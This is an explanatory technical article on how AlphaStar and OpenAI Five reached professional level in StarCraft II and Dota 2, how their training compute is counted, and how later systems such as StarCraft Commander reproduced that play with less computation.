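# Cheaper reproductions of professional-level StarCraft II and MOBA play after AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

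## StarCraft II, MOBA games and the two systems that first reached professional level

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are computer programs that beat professional video game players. AlphaStar, from London-based DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a war game between two players. OpenAI Five, from the American company OpenAI, plays Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Both had reached professional level by 2019, after training for weeks or months on large clusters of specialised processors. Within about three years, several other programs were reported to play at expert or professional level, most of them with far less computation: StarCraft Commander, TStarBot-X and DI-star in StarCraft II, and Tencent's JueWu in the mobile game Honor of Kings. Comparing them with the originals requires knowing what AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had to play, how they learned and what hardware they used. Those details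 help establish whether the later programs did the same thing, and how much of the reduction in computation came from better ideas rather than an easier task or inherited knowledge.

### The games

StarCraft II, published by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time strategy game in which players don't take turns and play continues even if they do nothing. Competitive games are usually between two players, each controlling one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with its own units, buildings and mechanics. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. The player uses these to produce more workers, production buildings, technology and an army. Whoever loses every building loses the game. Players must manage their economy ("macro") and control individual units in fights ("micro") at the same time. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), whose paper *StarCraft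 II* opened the game to researchers as a test environment, report that humans take 30 to 300 actions a minute and that professionals often exceed 500. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour.

The screen shows one part of the map in detail, and a small overview map shows the whole map in less detail. Under a rule called the fog of war, players can see enemy forces only when one of their own units is nearby. To find out what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to scout, and an opponent preparing a surprise has good reason to kill it. Early choices matter a lot, but the value of a building put up in the second minute may not become clear until the armies fight much later.

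No single plan is best in StarCraft II. An early attack tends to beat an opponent who has spent everything on workers, a cautious defence tends to beat the early attack, and the player who spent on workers tends to outgrow the cautious defender. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the Nature article on AlphaStar, call such strategies non-transitive, meaning that A defeats B and B defeats C, yet A loses to C. A learning program can therefore keep beating its latest opponent indefinitely while only cycling through the same strategies.

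In a multiplayer online battle arena, or MOBA, each player controls one character, called a hero, instead of an army. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the "ancient", a structure in the other team's base. Creeps, small soldiers that no player controls, walk towards the enemy base throughout the game. They are a source of gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger. Fog hides whatever is far from a team's units and buildings, but teammates share their view. A game lasts about 45 minutes, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of its system. Honor of Kings is a MOBA for mobile phones. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows its screen, with a movement control at the bottom left, buttons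 for the hero's abilities at the bottom right and a small map of the arena at the top left.

Before the fighting starts, the teams take turns drafting heroes that work well together and counter the other side's picks, so the size of the task depends heavily on how many heroes are available. OpenAI Five's pool of 17 heroes allows 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams. The survey *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives about 1.56 × 10^16 for 113 heroes in Honor of Kings. This is about three billion times as many, but the ratio overstates the difference in difficulty because a network can reuse much of what it learns about a hero in other line-ups.

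### How the programs learn

Each system uses a neural network called the policy, which takes in the observations so far and assigns a probability to every available action. The program draws its next action from those probabilities. A value network estimates the game's outcome from the same position. This estimate is needed only during training, so AlphaStar's designers also gave the value network the opponent's hidden information at that stage. In a test against fixed opponents, Vinyals and colleagues measured an average win rate of 82 percent with that information and 22 percent without it.

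Imitation learning gives a policy its initial skill. The network goes through recorded human games, called replays, and predicts the player's next action at each step. Training adjusts the weights to make the action the player chose more probable. Reinforcement learning can go beyond the human examples. The program plays, receives rewards, and makes actions more probable when they lead to more reward than the value network predicted. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is called the action's "advantage".

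OpenAI Five used a form of reinforcement learning called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its probability at the time of play, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. Once an update has raised the probability of a good action by 20 percent, raising it further earns nothing, and the same holds for lowering the probability of a bad action. The limit matters because the policy produces its own training data: one reckless step can spoil the games from which it would have to recover.

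In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and 20 percent against older ones, which makes a policy less likely to forget how to beat strategies it no longer uses. An older method, fictitious self-play, trains against all past versions equally often. It avoids cycles but wastes many games on opponents that almost always lose. AlphaStar used a variant called prioritized fictitious self-play, in which agent A meets a past opponent B with a probability proportional to f(x), where x is A's chance of beating B. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p. With p = 2, an opponent that A beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that A beats 90 percent of the time has a weight of 0.01, so A meets the harder opponent 25 times as often. For agents that would otherwise only lose badly, the designers switched to f(x)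 = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength.

League training extends self-play to a population of agents with different roles. The main agents have to become strong against every opponent. In AlphaStar's league, they spent 35 percent of their games on plain self-play, 50 percent on prioritized games against all past members of the league, and 15 percent on games against old exploiters and opponents they could no longer beat. A main exploiter trains only against the main agents, to expose their weaknesses. A league exploiter trains against every past member and searches for a strategy that no league member can counter. Exploiters need not be good all-round players. One may win with a single odd attack that any prepared opponent would stop, which forces the main agent to learn a defense. After adding a frozen copy of itself to the league, a main exploiter always resets to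 the weights from imitation learning, and a league exploiter does so a quarter of the time, to restart the search.

In a reduced experiment on one map with one race, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. (The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.) Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same experiments support the concern about cycles. Plain self-play scored almost as high as the mixture of self-play and prioritized games, 1,519 against 1,540, but its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture.

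League training alone does not discover unfamiliar strategies. A policy that fights well with ground units does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it handles them badly, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft before it has learned to use them. AlphaStar addresses this with the z-statistic, a summary of one human game that lists the first 20 buildings and units in order and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared. In many training games, the agent receives a z from a human replay and earns extra reward for following it. The reward depends on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human's and how many entries differ between the two records. Throughout training, a separate penalty applies when the agent's action probabilities drift from those of the imitation-trained policy.

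This training takes a very large number of games, and both laboratories split the work using what engineers call an actor-learner arrangement. Ordinary processors (CPUs) run thousands of copies of the game. Chips built for parallel arithmetic, either graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), run the policy, which chooses the actions in those games. Another group of these chips, the learner, collects the resulting experience, updates the policy's weights and sends them back.

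The weakness of this setup is that the policy has already changed by the time a stretch of play reaches the learner. Berner and colleagues found that data about eight versions old slowed early training considerably, and that using each sample two or three times could halve training speed. They therefore had the game machines send in data after every half minute or so of play, and aimed to use each sample about once. DeepMind instead replayed each sample twice and corrected for its age. A method called V-trace weights each update by the ratio of the action's current probability to its original one, capped at 1. Another rule, UPGO, pushes the policy towards stretches of play that went better than expected. Against fixed opponents, V-trace alone gave a 49 percent win rate. A different update for the value network raised it to 73 percent, and adding UPGO raised it to 82 percent.

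### AlphaStar

DeepMind presented two versions of AlphaStar, and the figures for one do not apply to the other. The first, announced on 24 January 2019 in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), had beaten the professionals Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch by five games to none each in December 2018. The Nature article, published online on 30 October 2019, calls that program a "different, preliminary version" and reports a new one that was rated at Grandmaster level, the top league of the online ladder, with all three races.

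| | Demonstration, January 2019 | Nature article, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss only | Terran, Protoss and Zerg, against all three |
| Maps in games against people | One | Four |
| View | All visible units on the map at once | A movable camera, as for human players |
| Limit on actions | Looser | At most 22 non-duplicate actions in 5 seconds |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
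| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |

Playing through a camera is a handicap because the player must decide where to look, which takes a human time and attention. The demonstration version had an open view and could take in distant units without making that decision. That winter DeepMind also spent seven days training a prototype that used the camera, and it lost an exhibition game to MaNa. A later system that plays one race on one map is closer in scope to the January program than to the one in Nature, whichever its paper uses for comparison.

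The published AlphaStar has 139 million parameters, but only 55 million are needed during play. It first learned to imitate humans from 971,000 replays by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR, the ladder's skill score) above 3,500, the top 22 percent. It then trained on 16,000 winning games by players above 6,200. Before any reinforcement learning, the agents averaged 3,699 MMR, better than 84 percent of human players. Anyone who can obtain the replays can therefore start reinforcement learning from a respectable player.

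Another reduced experiment, limited to 10^10 steps, tested how much the human games contributed to the rest of training. On its Elo scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the strongest built-in bot in the comparison scores 603. Reinforcement learning without human data reached 149. Starting from the imitation-trained weights gave 1,020, adding the penalty for drifting from human play raised this to 1,400, and adding the z-statistic raised it to 1,540. At that budget, the program lost to the built-in bot without the replays and beat it easily with them, but the experiment doesn't show whether a much longer run could have succeeded without human data.

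The league trained 12 agents in parallel, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. It accumulated almost 900 frozen players over the 44 days. According to DeepMind's post on the published version (2019), the league started only from imitation-trained agents and reused none from earlier experiments. It therefore drew on design knowledge from the January league but used none of that league's weights.

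The article gives hardware per agent, so the totals here are calculated for twelve agents. Each agent used 16 eight-core TPUs to choose actions and another 128 TPU cores for its learner, or 256 cores per agent and 3,072 in total. For each agent, 16,000 matches ran at once on CPUs "roughly equivalent" to 150 processors with 28 cores each, or 4,200 cores per agent and 50,400 in total. The CPU total is less exact than the TPU total because it relies on that rough equivalence and leaves out the extra machines that played evaluation games.

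### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned by PPO and self-play, without human replays. An early OpenAI description of the project said it used "no human data", but its reward and hand-written rules drew on human knowledge. Besides winning, the reward counted signals such as deaths and collected resources, which the team chose based on its own knowledge of Dota. The hand-written rules set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, controlled the courier that delivers items, and chose which items to keep in reserve. AlphaStar learned comparable decisions, such as build orders, with human replays as a guide.

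OpenAI Five also played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player temporarily control several units. It learned from games with randomly chosen heroes rather than drafted ones. For drafts, the engineers tabulated the network's estimated chance of winning for every possible pair of line-ups, then searched the table for the pick with the best worst-case chance.

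The network had about 159 million parameters, most of them in a single recurrent layer that carries memory from step to step. Five copies with the same weights played the five heroes. Each copy acted on every fourth frame, about 20,000 times in a match, and each time received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see. A human has to click around the map to gather the same information. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this difference but do not believe it significantly biased the comparison with people.

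OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, and on 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions. About 180 days of those ten months were actual training, and the rest went to restarts and returns to earlier versions. Training also took so long because Valve, the publisher, kept changing Dota 2, and the team kept adding heroes, items and observations. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the engineers developed a method they called surgery, in which they enlarged or altered the network without changing how it played, then continued training. They did this more than twenty times. A system built later for a finished environment doesn't need these steps, and when OpenAI retrained from scratch in a fixed environment, it needed only a fraction of the computation.

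According to the published figures, the run used between 480 and 1,536 GPUs to update the network, up to 1,440 more to choose actions, and between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs (evidently meaning cores) to run the games. If both GPU counts peaked at the same time, the total was 2,976. Because the scale varied, multiplying the peak by the run's ten months would overstate the amount of computation.

OpenAI had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms for Dota and concluded instead that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Scale was enough for this one success, but a single run whose rules changed along the way could not show whether so much of it was necessary.

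### The later systems

- December 2019: an agent for one-against-one games of Honor of Kings, in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).
- November 2020: JueWu-SL, which learned Honor of Kings by imitation of human games, in *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020).
- November 2020: an Honor of Kings system with a pool of 40 heroes, in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.
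- November 2020: an open-source study of league training for the full game of StarCraft II, by Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*.
- December 2020: StarCraft Commander, a StarCraft II agent for one race on one map.
- By 2022: DI-star, an open StarCraft II program.

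## How the cost of a game-playing system is counted

Papers on game-playing programs report the resources used in training in several units, and the ratio between two systems can change a great deal depending on the unit. Some papers count only the arithmetic that updates the network, while others include the hardware used to play the games. Almost all leave out the experiments before the final run.

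### Units of cost

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that processors carry out during training. For large runs, researchers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. This unit is useful for comparing systems trained on different hardware, because an operation is the same amount of arithmetic on any processor. Many developers list their processors and the number of training days instead of a FLOP total, so readers have to estimate the total themselves.

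Device-hours are the number of devices multiplied by the hours they run. They are close to what a laboratory pays for, but the number of cores in a device varies. AlphaStar's league used 384 TPU devices for 44 days, or about 406,000 device-hours. Each device has eight cores, so the run took about 3.2 million core-hours. Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X on 144 GPUs for 57 days, or about 197,000 GPU-hours. AlphaStar therefore used about twice as much hardware time if each TPU device is counted as one unit, or 16 times as much if each core is. Neither ratio accounts for the difference in speed between a TPU core and a GPU.

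Neither unit normally covers the CPU cores that run the game, which can be a large part of the bill. Berner and colleagues estimate that the GPUs updating the network, the GPUs choosing actions, and the CPUs running the games each accounted for roughly 30 percent of spending on OpenAI Five, with overheads making up the rest.

Reinforcement learning papers also count frames, meaning steps of play. The game machines generate frames and send them to the learner, which consumes a frame each time it uses it for an update. AlphaStar's learners received 300,000 new frames a second and used each one twice, so they consumed about 600,000 a second. TStarBot-X used each frame about five times, so it consumed frames at 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate but generated them at only 1/73. Over the whole of training, the fractions were about 1/23 and 1/56, because TStarBot-X trained for 13 days longer. Yet it had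 more than a quarter as many CPU cores as AlphaStar.

Experience can also be counted in years of game time, which are easier to picture. OpenAI put OpenAI Five's experience at about 45,000 years of Dota, an average of 250 years a day. That average matches the 180 days of actual training, not the ten months on the calendar. According to the Nature article, each AlphaStar agent received about 25,000 new steps a second, and its steps were 370 milliseconds apart on average. Over 44 days, that gives about 1,100 years per agent and 13,000 for the league. Game time shows how much practice a program needed, but it is a poor measure of computation because a large network does far more arithmetic per step than a small one.

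The length of a run is a poor guide to its cost, since a laboratory can shorten the run by adding hardware. Berner and colleagues tested this early in training by varying the batch size, the amount of play used for each update. With eight times the batch size and eight times the hardware, the program reached a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast, so the faster run used about three times as much computation. They suspect that larger batches give a bigger speedup later in training. Even so, a team that accepts a longer run may report less total computation without having a better method.

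### Converting AlphaStar's hardware into FLOP

Vinyals and colleagues give no FLOP total for AlphaStar, but their hardware figures allow an estimate:

FLOP = agents × devices per agent × peak speed × seconds × utilization

= 12 × 32 × (420 × 10^12) × (44 × 86,400) × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained in parallel | 12 | Reported |
| TPU v3 devices per agent | 32 | Reported |
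| Length of league training | 44 days | Reported |
| Peak speed of one device | 420 teraflop/s | Hardware specification |
| Utilization | 33 percent | Assumed |

The result equals about 2,300 petaflop/s-days. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a processor sustains in practice, since it often has to wait for data. One third is a common guess for large training runs, but nobody outside DeepMind can check that figure for this run. At 20 percent utilization the total would be 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 50 percent it would be 3.1 × 10^23.

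The word "TPU" is another source of error, because it can mean either a single chip or a device with four chips and eight cores. The speed of 420 teraflop/s is for the whole device. If AlphaStar had used 32 chips per agent instead of 32 devices, the total would be four times lower, about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The article's description of the infrastructure supports the higher figure, because 256 cores per agent equals 32 eight-core devices. The technology news site The Register (2019) also interpreted the total as 384 units with eight cores each.

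Half of this hardware updated the network, while the other half ran inference (choosing actions in the training games). If both halves were equally busy, the updates took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, but the article doesn't report how busy either half was. The estimate leaves out the initial imitation learning and all CPU computation.

OpenAI had better information about its own run and counted the operations more directly. Berner and colleagues divided the training into segments between major changes. For each segment, they multiplied the number of updates by the number of GPUs and by the operations each GPU performed per update, which they measured with a software tool. The total had reached 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days (6.7 × 10^22 FLOP) by the match against OG on 13 April 2019, and 820 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when training ended nine days later.

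This method avoids guessing the utilization, but it leaves out inference. Comparing the two published-style totals therefore makes AlphaStar appear to have used three times as much compute as OpenAI Five. Counting only the updates reduces the ratio to about 1.5. OpenAI Five also used more than three times as many years of game time as AlphaStar.

### The final run and the work behind it

All these totals cover the final run, which produced the program people played against. Researchers usually leave out the trial runs, tests of individual components and failed ideas that came before it, because the final run is much easier to count.

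Two studies of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, show how much the total depends on which models are counted. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for training the smaller of the two main models in the original Transformer paper, and 2.3 × 10^19 for the larger. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives 4.0 × 10^19 for all the models trained for the same paper, including those that tested single components. That is 12 times the compute used for the smaller model and 1.7 times that used for the larger. The researchers used at least this much, and possibly more, because unsuccessful experiments often go unpublished. The total also excludes the earlier research they built on. Barnett points out, however, that they might have been able to invent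 the Transformer with less compute than this.

For OpenAI Five, it is hard to separate the final run from development. When designers want to change a program after five months of training, they can start again with a new network or alter the old one and continue. The usual method of counting includes those five months in the total only if they continue, even though the months use the same amount of compute either way. OpenAI altered its network and continued, a method it called surgery, and for this reason Berner and colleagues advise readers to take their total "with a large grain of salt".

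The main difficulty in surgery was choosing starting values for the new weights. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + b₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + b₂. To widen the first layer, the engineers added random rows to W₁ and random entries to b₁, then added matching columns of zeros to W₂. The new units produce output, but the next layer multiplies it by zero, so z is unchanged. Further training moves the new weights in W₂ away from zero where the new units are useful. Weights for new inputs, such as a timer for a game event, also started at zero.

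This method doesn't work for the recurrent layer, because its output feeds back into itself. In August 2018, the engineers doubled the size of that layer, which increased the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. They set the new weights to small random values, as large as possible without noticeably weakening the program. When they added actions or changed rules, they tried to introduce the change in a growing share of training games, and went back if the program's skill fell.

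The operations on the network added to the cost. After each one, the machines ran for several hours without updating the network's weights, while the statistics that guide the updates settled. Some operations failed, and the engineers had to undo them. The method also couldn't remove an input, so the network kept receiving obsolete ones, fixed at a constant value.

### Rerun

After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch to measure how much surgery had saved. Rerun used the final network design and the final version of the game from the start. Its training used 512 GPUs to update the network, another 512 to choose actions, and 51,200 CPUs to run the games. Its GPU count was near the low end of the range used in the original run.

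Rerun trained for two months and used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five. It won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. (The paper gives both 12 June and 12 July 2019 as the end of the run, which began on 18 May. The later date must be right, because the paper also records a change of settings on day 42.) OpenAI stopped the training while Rerun was still improving. Rerun must have matched OpenAI Five before its win rate reached 98 percent, so it needed somewhat less than a fifth of the computation to reach equal skill. The win rate is good evidence that Rerun was stronger, but the games were all against a single, closely related opponent, and human teams might have found weaknesses that OpenAI Five did not.

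Rerun also benefited from the engineers' experience with the settings that control training. They had tried many changes to these settings during the original run and reversed some. For Rerun they simplified the schedule and changed only four settings: the learning rate, the reward for exploring varied actions, the weight of the team's reward relative to the individual hero's, and how far ahead the program looked for rewards.

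Surgery was a reasonable way to develop the program because nobody knew the final design in advance, even though the finished design took much less compute to train on its own. Berner and colleagues calculate that training from scratch after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. If each attempt had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly four times what OpenAI used for the original run.

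### Whether the fivefold fall was algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, define this kind of progress as a fall over time in the computation needed to reach a past capability. Their main example is image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential early network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. They list Rerun in the same table as a fivefold gain in two months, or a halving every 25 days.

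That rate makes little sense as a trend, because if it continued for a year, the training compute needed would fall about 25,000-fold. The two-month interval is also doubtful. If Rerun finished on 12 July, three months had passed since the OG match, and the same calculation gives a halving time of 39 days. Hernandez and Brown mark the entry with an asterisk and explain that a short project by one group belongs to a "different regime" from the work of a whole field. But they also cite the fast gains in Dota and Go to argue that their image-recognition figure, a 25-fold gain from 2012 to 2018, probably understates algorithmic progress on the largest AI systems. The Dota result gives that argument little support.

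There is still a reasonable case for counting Rerun. The definition doesn't require a new learning algorithm, and better settings and a better network design also save computation. By May 2019 OpenAI had a training recipe it had lacked in June 2018, and anyone with that recipe could have trained an equally strong program with 150 petaflop/s-days of computation. The original run also levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, so something in its training history was limiting it.

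The main objection is that OpenAI Five and Rerun had different tasks. OpenAI Five spent months learning versions of Dota that Valve later replaced, and it had to adjust each time. Hernandez and Brown concede that a "hard to pin portion" of its extra compute came from these changes. Rerun could not have started in June 2018, even if OpenAI had known exactly how to train it, because the version of the game it learned did not yet exist. Rerun also used the same learning method as OpenAI Five, PPO with self-play.

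Training the June 2018 design from scratch on the final version of Dota, with as few alterations as possible, could separate these causes. The difference between the compute it needed and Rerun's would be the gain from better design and settings, and the rest of the fivefold reduction would come from the changing game and the repeated surgery. Without that comparison, the fivefold figure is an upper limit on what better design and settings contributed at the original's skill level only if Rerun needed little compute to progress beyond that level. It is safer to treat the figure as the difference in compute between working out how to train a program and training it again once the method is known.

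Image recognition has a milder form of the same problem. Hernandez and Brown calculate that their 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, since the model had almost reached its final accuracy by then. Any gain measured this way reflects waste in the first run as well as later researchers' ideas.

AlphaStar's total contains less of this kind of waste, because DeepMind reused no earlier agents in the 44-day league. The estimate of 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP is therefore more comparable to the figure for Rerun than to the one for the original OpenAI Five. It leaves out the January league and other trials, which are treated as development. If a later StarCraft II program needed a fifth of AlphaStar's computation, the saving could not come from avoiding months of surgery, although the program could still have benefited from DeepMind's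 published design.

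## StarCraft Commander: one race on one map with far fewer games

StarCraft Commander (SCC) is a StarCraft II program from inspir.ai, a company in Beijing. Like AlphaStar, it learned by imitating human games and then by playing in a league, and in June 2020 it beat two professional players. *SCC* (Wang, Song et al., 2021) reports that the program needed an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. The team developed it around the time DeepMind presented the first AlphaStar in January 2019, and took their main ideas from AlphaStar. DeepMind had not yet published the details, so the team worked out much of the network and the training by experiment. The finished program also uses ideas from DeepMind's October 2019 Nature article, including the z-statistic.

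SCC's task is close to the January AlphaStar's. It plays Terran, and its league games were all Terran against Terran on the map Triton. It reads the properties of every visible unit directly, without moving a camera. Wang and colleagues say the method would work for any race and that they chose one to save computation and testing.

### The network

SCC's network has the same overall layout as AlphaStar's. Three encoders process single numbers (such as the amount of minerals), the overview map and the list of units. An LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, combines their outputs. Six output heads choose the parts of an action: what to do, which units should do it, which unit to target, which place to target, whether to queue the order, and how long to wait before the next observation.

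DeepMind had already shown that several parts of this layout improved play. Vinyals and colleagues tested imitation-trained agents against the elite bot, the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. A basic network won 0 percent of its games, and adding four components one at a time raised this to 87 percent. SCC has a version of all four. DeepMind had named two of them, the transformer and the pointer network, in its January post.

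Shrinking the overview map saved the most memory. The map has six grids showing such things as terrain height, visibility and where units can walk or build. SCC's grids measure 64 by 64 cells, a quarter as many as AlphaStar's 128 by 128. This made each training sample 49.5 percent smaller, so the map must have accounted for about two thirds of the data. Imitation-trained networks performed almost identically with either size. The engineers also replaced 16 blocks of layers in the head that chooses the type of action with a single layer, with almost no loss in performance.

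Other changes were meant to make the network learn more from the same data. AlphaStar puts all units through one transformer, which updates each unit's description with information from the others, weighted by a mechanism called attention. SCC first divides the units into the player's own, the enemy's and neutral ones such as mineral fields. Each group has one attention block for relations within the group and two for relations with the other groups, and the network runs this whole process three times. The division lets the network learn separate rules for, say, how a soldier relates to a friendly tank and to an enemy one. It doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, because the network still compares every unit with every other.

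The network then has to condense a varying number of unit descriptions into a vector of fixed length. AlphaStar takes their average, and OpenAI Five takes their maximum. SCC uses attention-based pooling, which computes weighted averages of the form

Σ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ),

where uᵢ describes unit i, kᵢ is a second vector computed from that description, and q is a vector learned in training. The network has several such q vectors, so one average can give most weight to one kind of unit and the next average to another.

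SCC also lets the chosen action determine how the network selects a target. It scores each candidate unit by

score = v·tanh(W[q; u]),

where u describes the candidate, q summarises the situation and W is a learned matrix. In the standard formula v is the same for every action, but in SCC it depends on the action just chosen. An order to repair can therefore favour damaged friendly units, while an order to attack favours enemies nearby.

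The evidence for these last three changes is thin. Wang and colleagues report that attention-based pooling improved imitation learning, but they give no figures for its effect or for the effects of the separate unit groups and the target scores. They say that early versions of their network could not match the final one even with more data. They chose the design by its results in imitation learning, assuming that a network that imitates well will probably also do well in reinforcement learning.

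According to Han and colleagues, SCC's final network has 49 million parameters and AlphaStar's has 139 million, of which 84 million belong to its value network. The two policies are similar in size. Nearly all of the reduction comes from SCC's value network, which shares the policy's layers up to the LSTM's output and adds only a small part of its own. The smaller model allows larger batches during training.

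The shared layers probably had a drawback. AlphaStar's value network received information about the opponent's hidden units during training, which greatly improved results in DeepMind's test. SCC's policy cannot use this information, so a value network built on the policy's layers apparently cannot either. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this. Since SCC still beat professionals, the information may matter less in a full league than in DeepMind's test, where agents trained against fixed opponents.

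### Learning from replays

The imitation data consisted of 105,034 replays by players rated above 4,300 MMR: 34,487 games of Terran against Terran, 39,391 against Protoss and 31,156 against Zerg. AlphaStar used about nine times as many replays, but it trained a policy for each of three races.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of replays, the skill of the players and the batch size, then measured how often the resulting agents beat the elite bot.

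| Replays | Players' MMR | Batch size | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,638 | Above 4,300 | 3,850 | Just above 70% |
| 15,579 | Above 4,300 | 3,850 | Just above 70% |
| 105,034 | Above 4,300 | 3,850 | Just above 70% |
| 17,173 | Above 5,300 | 3,850 | About 85% |
| 105,034 | Above 4,300 | 7,700 | Higher than with a batch of 3,850 |
| 105,034, then 3,458 wins | Above 4,300, then above 5,500 | 15,400 in the first stage | Above 97% |

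With the smallest batch size, training on 23 times as many replays did not change the agent's peak performance, although the agent trained on the smallest set soon got worse after its peak, probably because it had begun to memorise its examples. The full set became useful only with larger batches. The 17,173 replays from players rated above 5,300 MMR produced a much better agent than a set of similar size from players above 4,300. The engineers trained the final agent on all the replays, then fine-tuned it on a small set of wins by very good players, with a learning rate a hundred times lower. DeepMind's fine-tuning on winning games had raised its Protoss agent's win rate against the same bot from 87 to 96 percent.

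These results are more informative about how much data is needed than about how much computation is needed. The computation used in imitation learning depends on the number of updates and the size of each batch, and the best agent used batches four times as large as those in the first experiments. A team with only a few thousand replays could still get a reasonable start. This is useful for games with few recordings, but StarCraft II has plenty.

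The elite bot is also a weak test. DeepMind puts it at about the level of a human in the gold league, the third lowest of seven. AlphaStar's imitation-trained agents won about as often against it as SCC's did, and they were better than 84 percent of players on the ladder. SCC's agent was plausibly about as good, but inspir.ai had no access to the ladder and did not report testing this agent against people. A tougher built-in bot sees the whole map and gathers resources faster. Against that bot, SCC's agent won 29 of 100 games on Triton when the bot played Terran, and only 10 or 11 when it played Protoss or Zerg.

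A win rate against one bot also doesn't measure variety, and reinforcement learning needs a variety of human strategies to start from. Wang and colleagues checked the variety of the final imitation-trained agent's play by comparing 400 games it played against itself with 400 human games on the same map. The numbers of bases, workers and barracks had similar distributions, as did the share of marines among the units. They did not report the same check for the agent trained on 4,638 replays. That agent could have learned one sound way of playing and missed most of the others. If so, a league starting from it might have been much weaker.

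### League training and agent branching

Each agent in the league learned by PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, where AlphaStar had used V-trace and UPGO. The quantity to be minimised was

L = L_PPO + L_entropy + L_KL.

The entropy term encourages varied actions, and the KL term, like AlphaStar's, penalizes drifting from the imitation-trained agent. At the start of each game, the program drew a z-statistic from human Terran-against-Terran games on Triton. The agent received rewards at every step for following this statistic, plus a reward for winning, and had a separate value estimate for each kind of reward.

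Imitation learning trains only the policy, so the value network's first predictions are nearly random. Advantages calculated from them would change a good policy in arbitrary ways. SCC therefore updated only the value network for the first 50 training steps. Each step took about three minutes, so this warm-up lasted about two and a half hours in a run of many weeks.

Wang and colleagues found that exploiters in their league took longer and longer to train. When exploiters restart from the imitation-trained weights, as AlphaStar's main exploiters did, each new one has to improve more than the last because the main agents keep getting better. When the main agent was given a particular z, it followed the strategy only in part, probably because there were hundreds of z-statistics and few examples of each. Its win rate against the main agent without a z ranged from 35 to 65 percent, depending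 on the strategy, so some human strategies could beat the main agent more often than not, even when played imperfectly.

Agent branching uses this. The engineers copy the current main agent and choose a z, such as the one with the highest win rate. The copy then trains with two rewards, one for winning and one for following that z. It can already gather resources and control an army, so its training can focus on a single strategy.

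The main example is the reaper rush, an early attack with reapers, fast Terran infantry that can jump up and down cliffs. Human players use it often, and it works very well when executed properly. An exploiter rewarded only for winning is unlikely to discover it, because a clumsy attempt loses. With the z of a human reaper rush, the exploiter gets feedback on its build order long before the game is decided. Wang and colleagues found that this made the exploiter much stronger, and that the main agent learned to handle the rush so well that it also stopped human players who tried it.

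According to DeepMind, the January league had already created new competitors by copying existing ones, and some had an extra incentive to build more of a particular unit. SCC combined this copying with the z-statistic from October. A disadvantage is that a copied exploiter starts with the main agent's habits, so much of its variety has to come from z, which can only describe strategies that some human has played.

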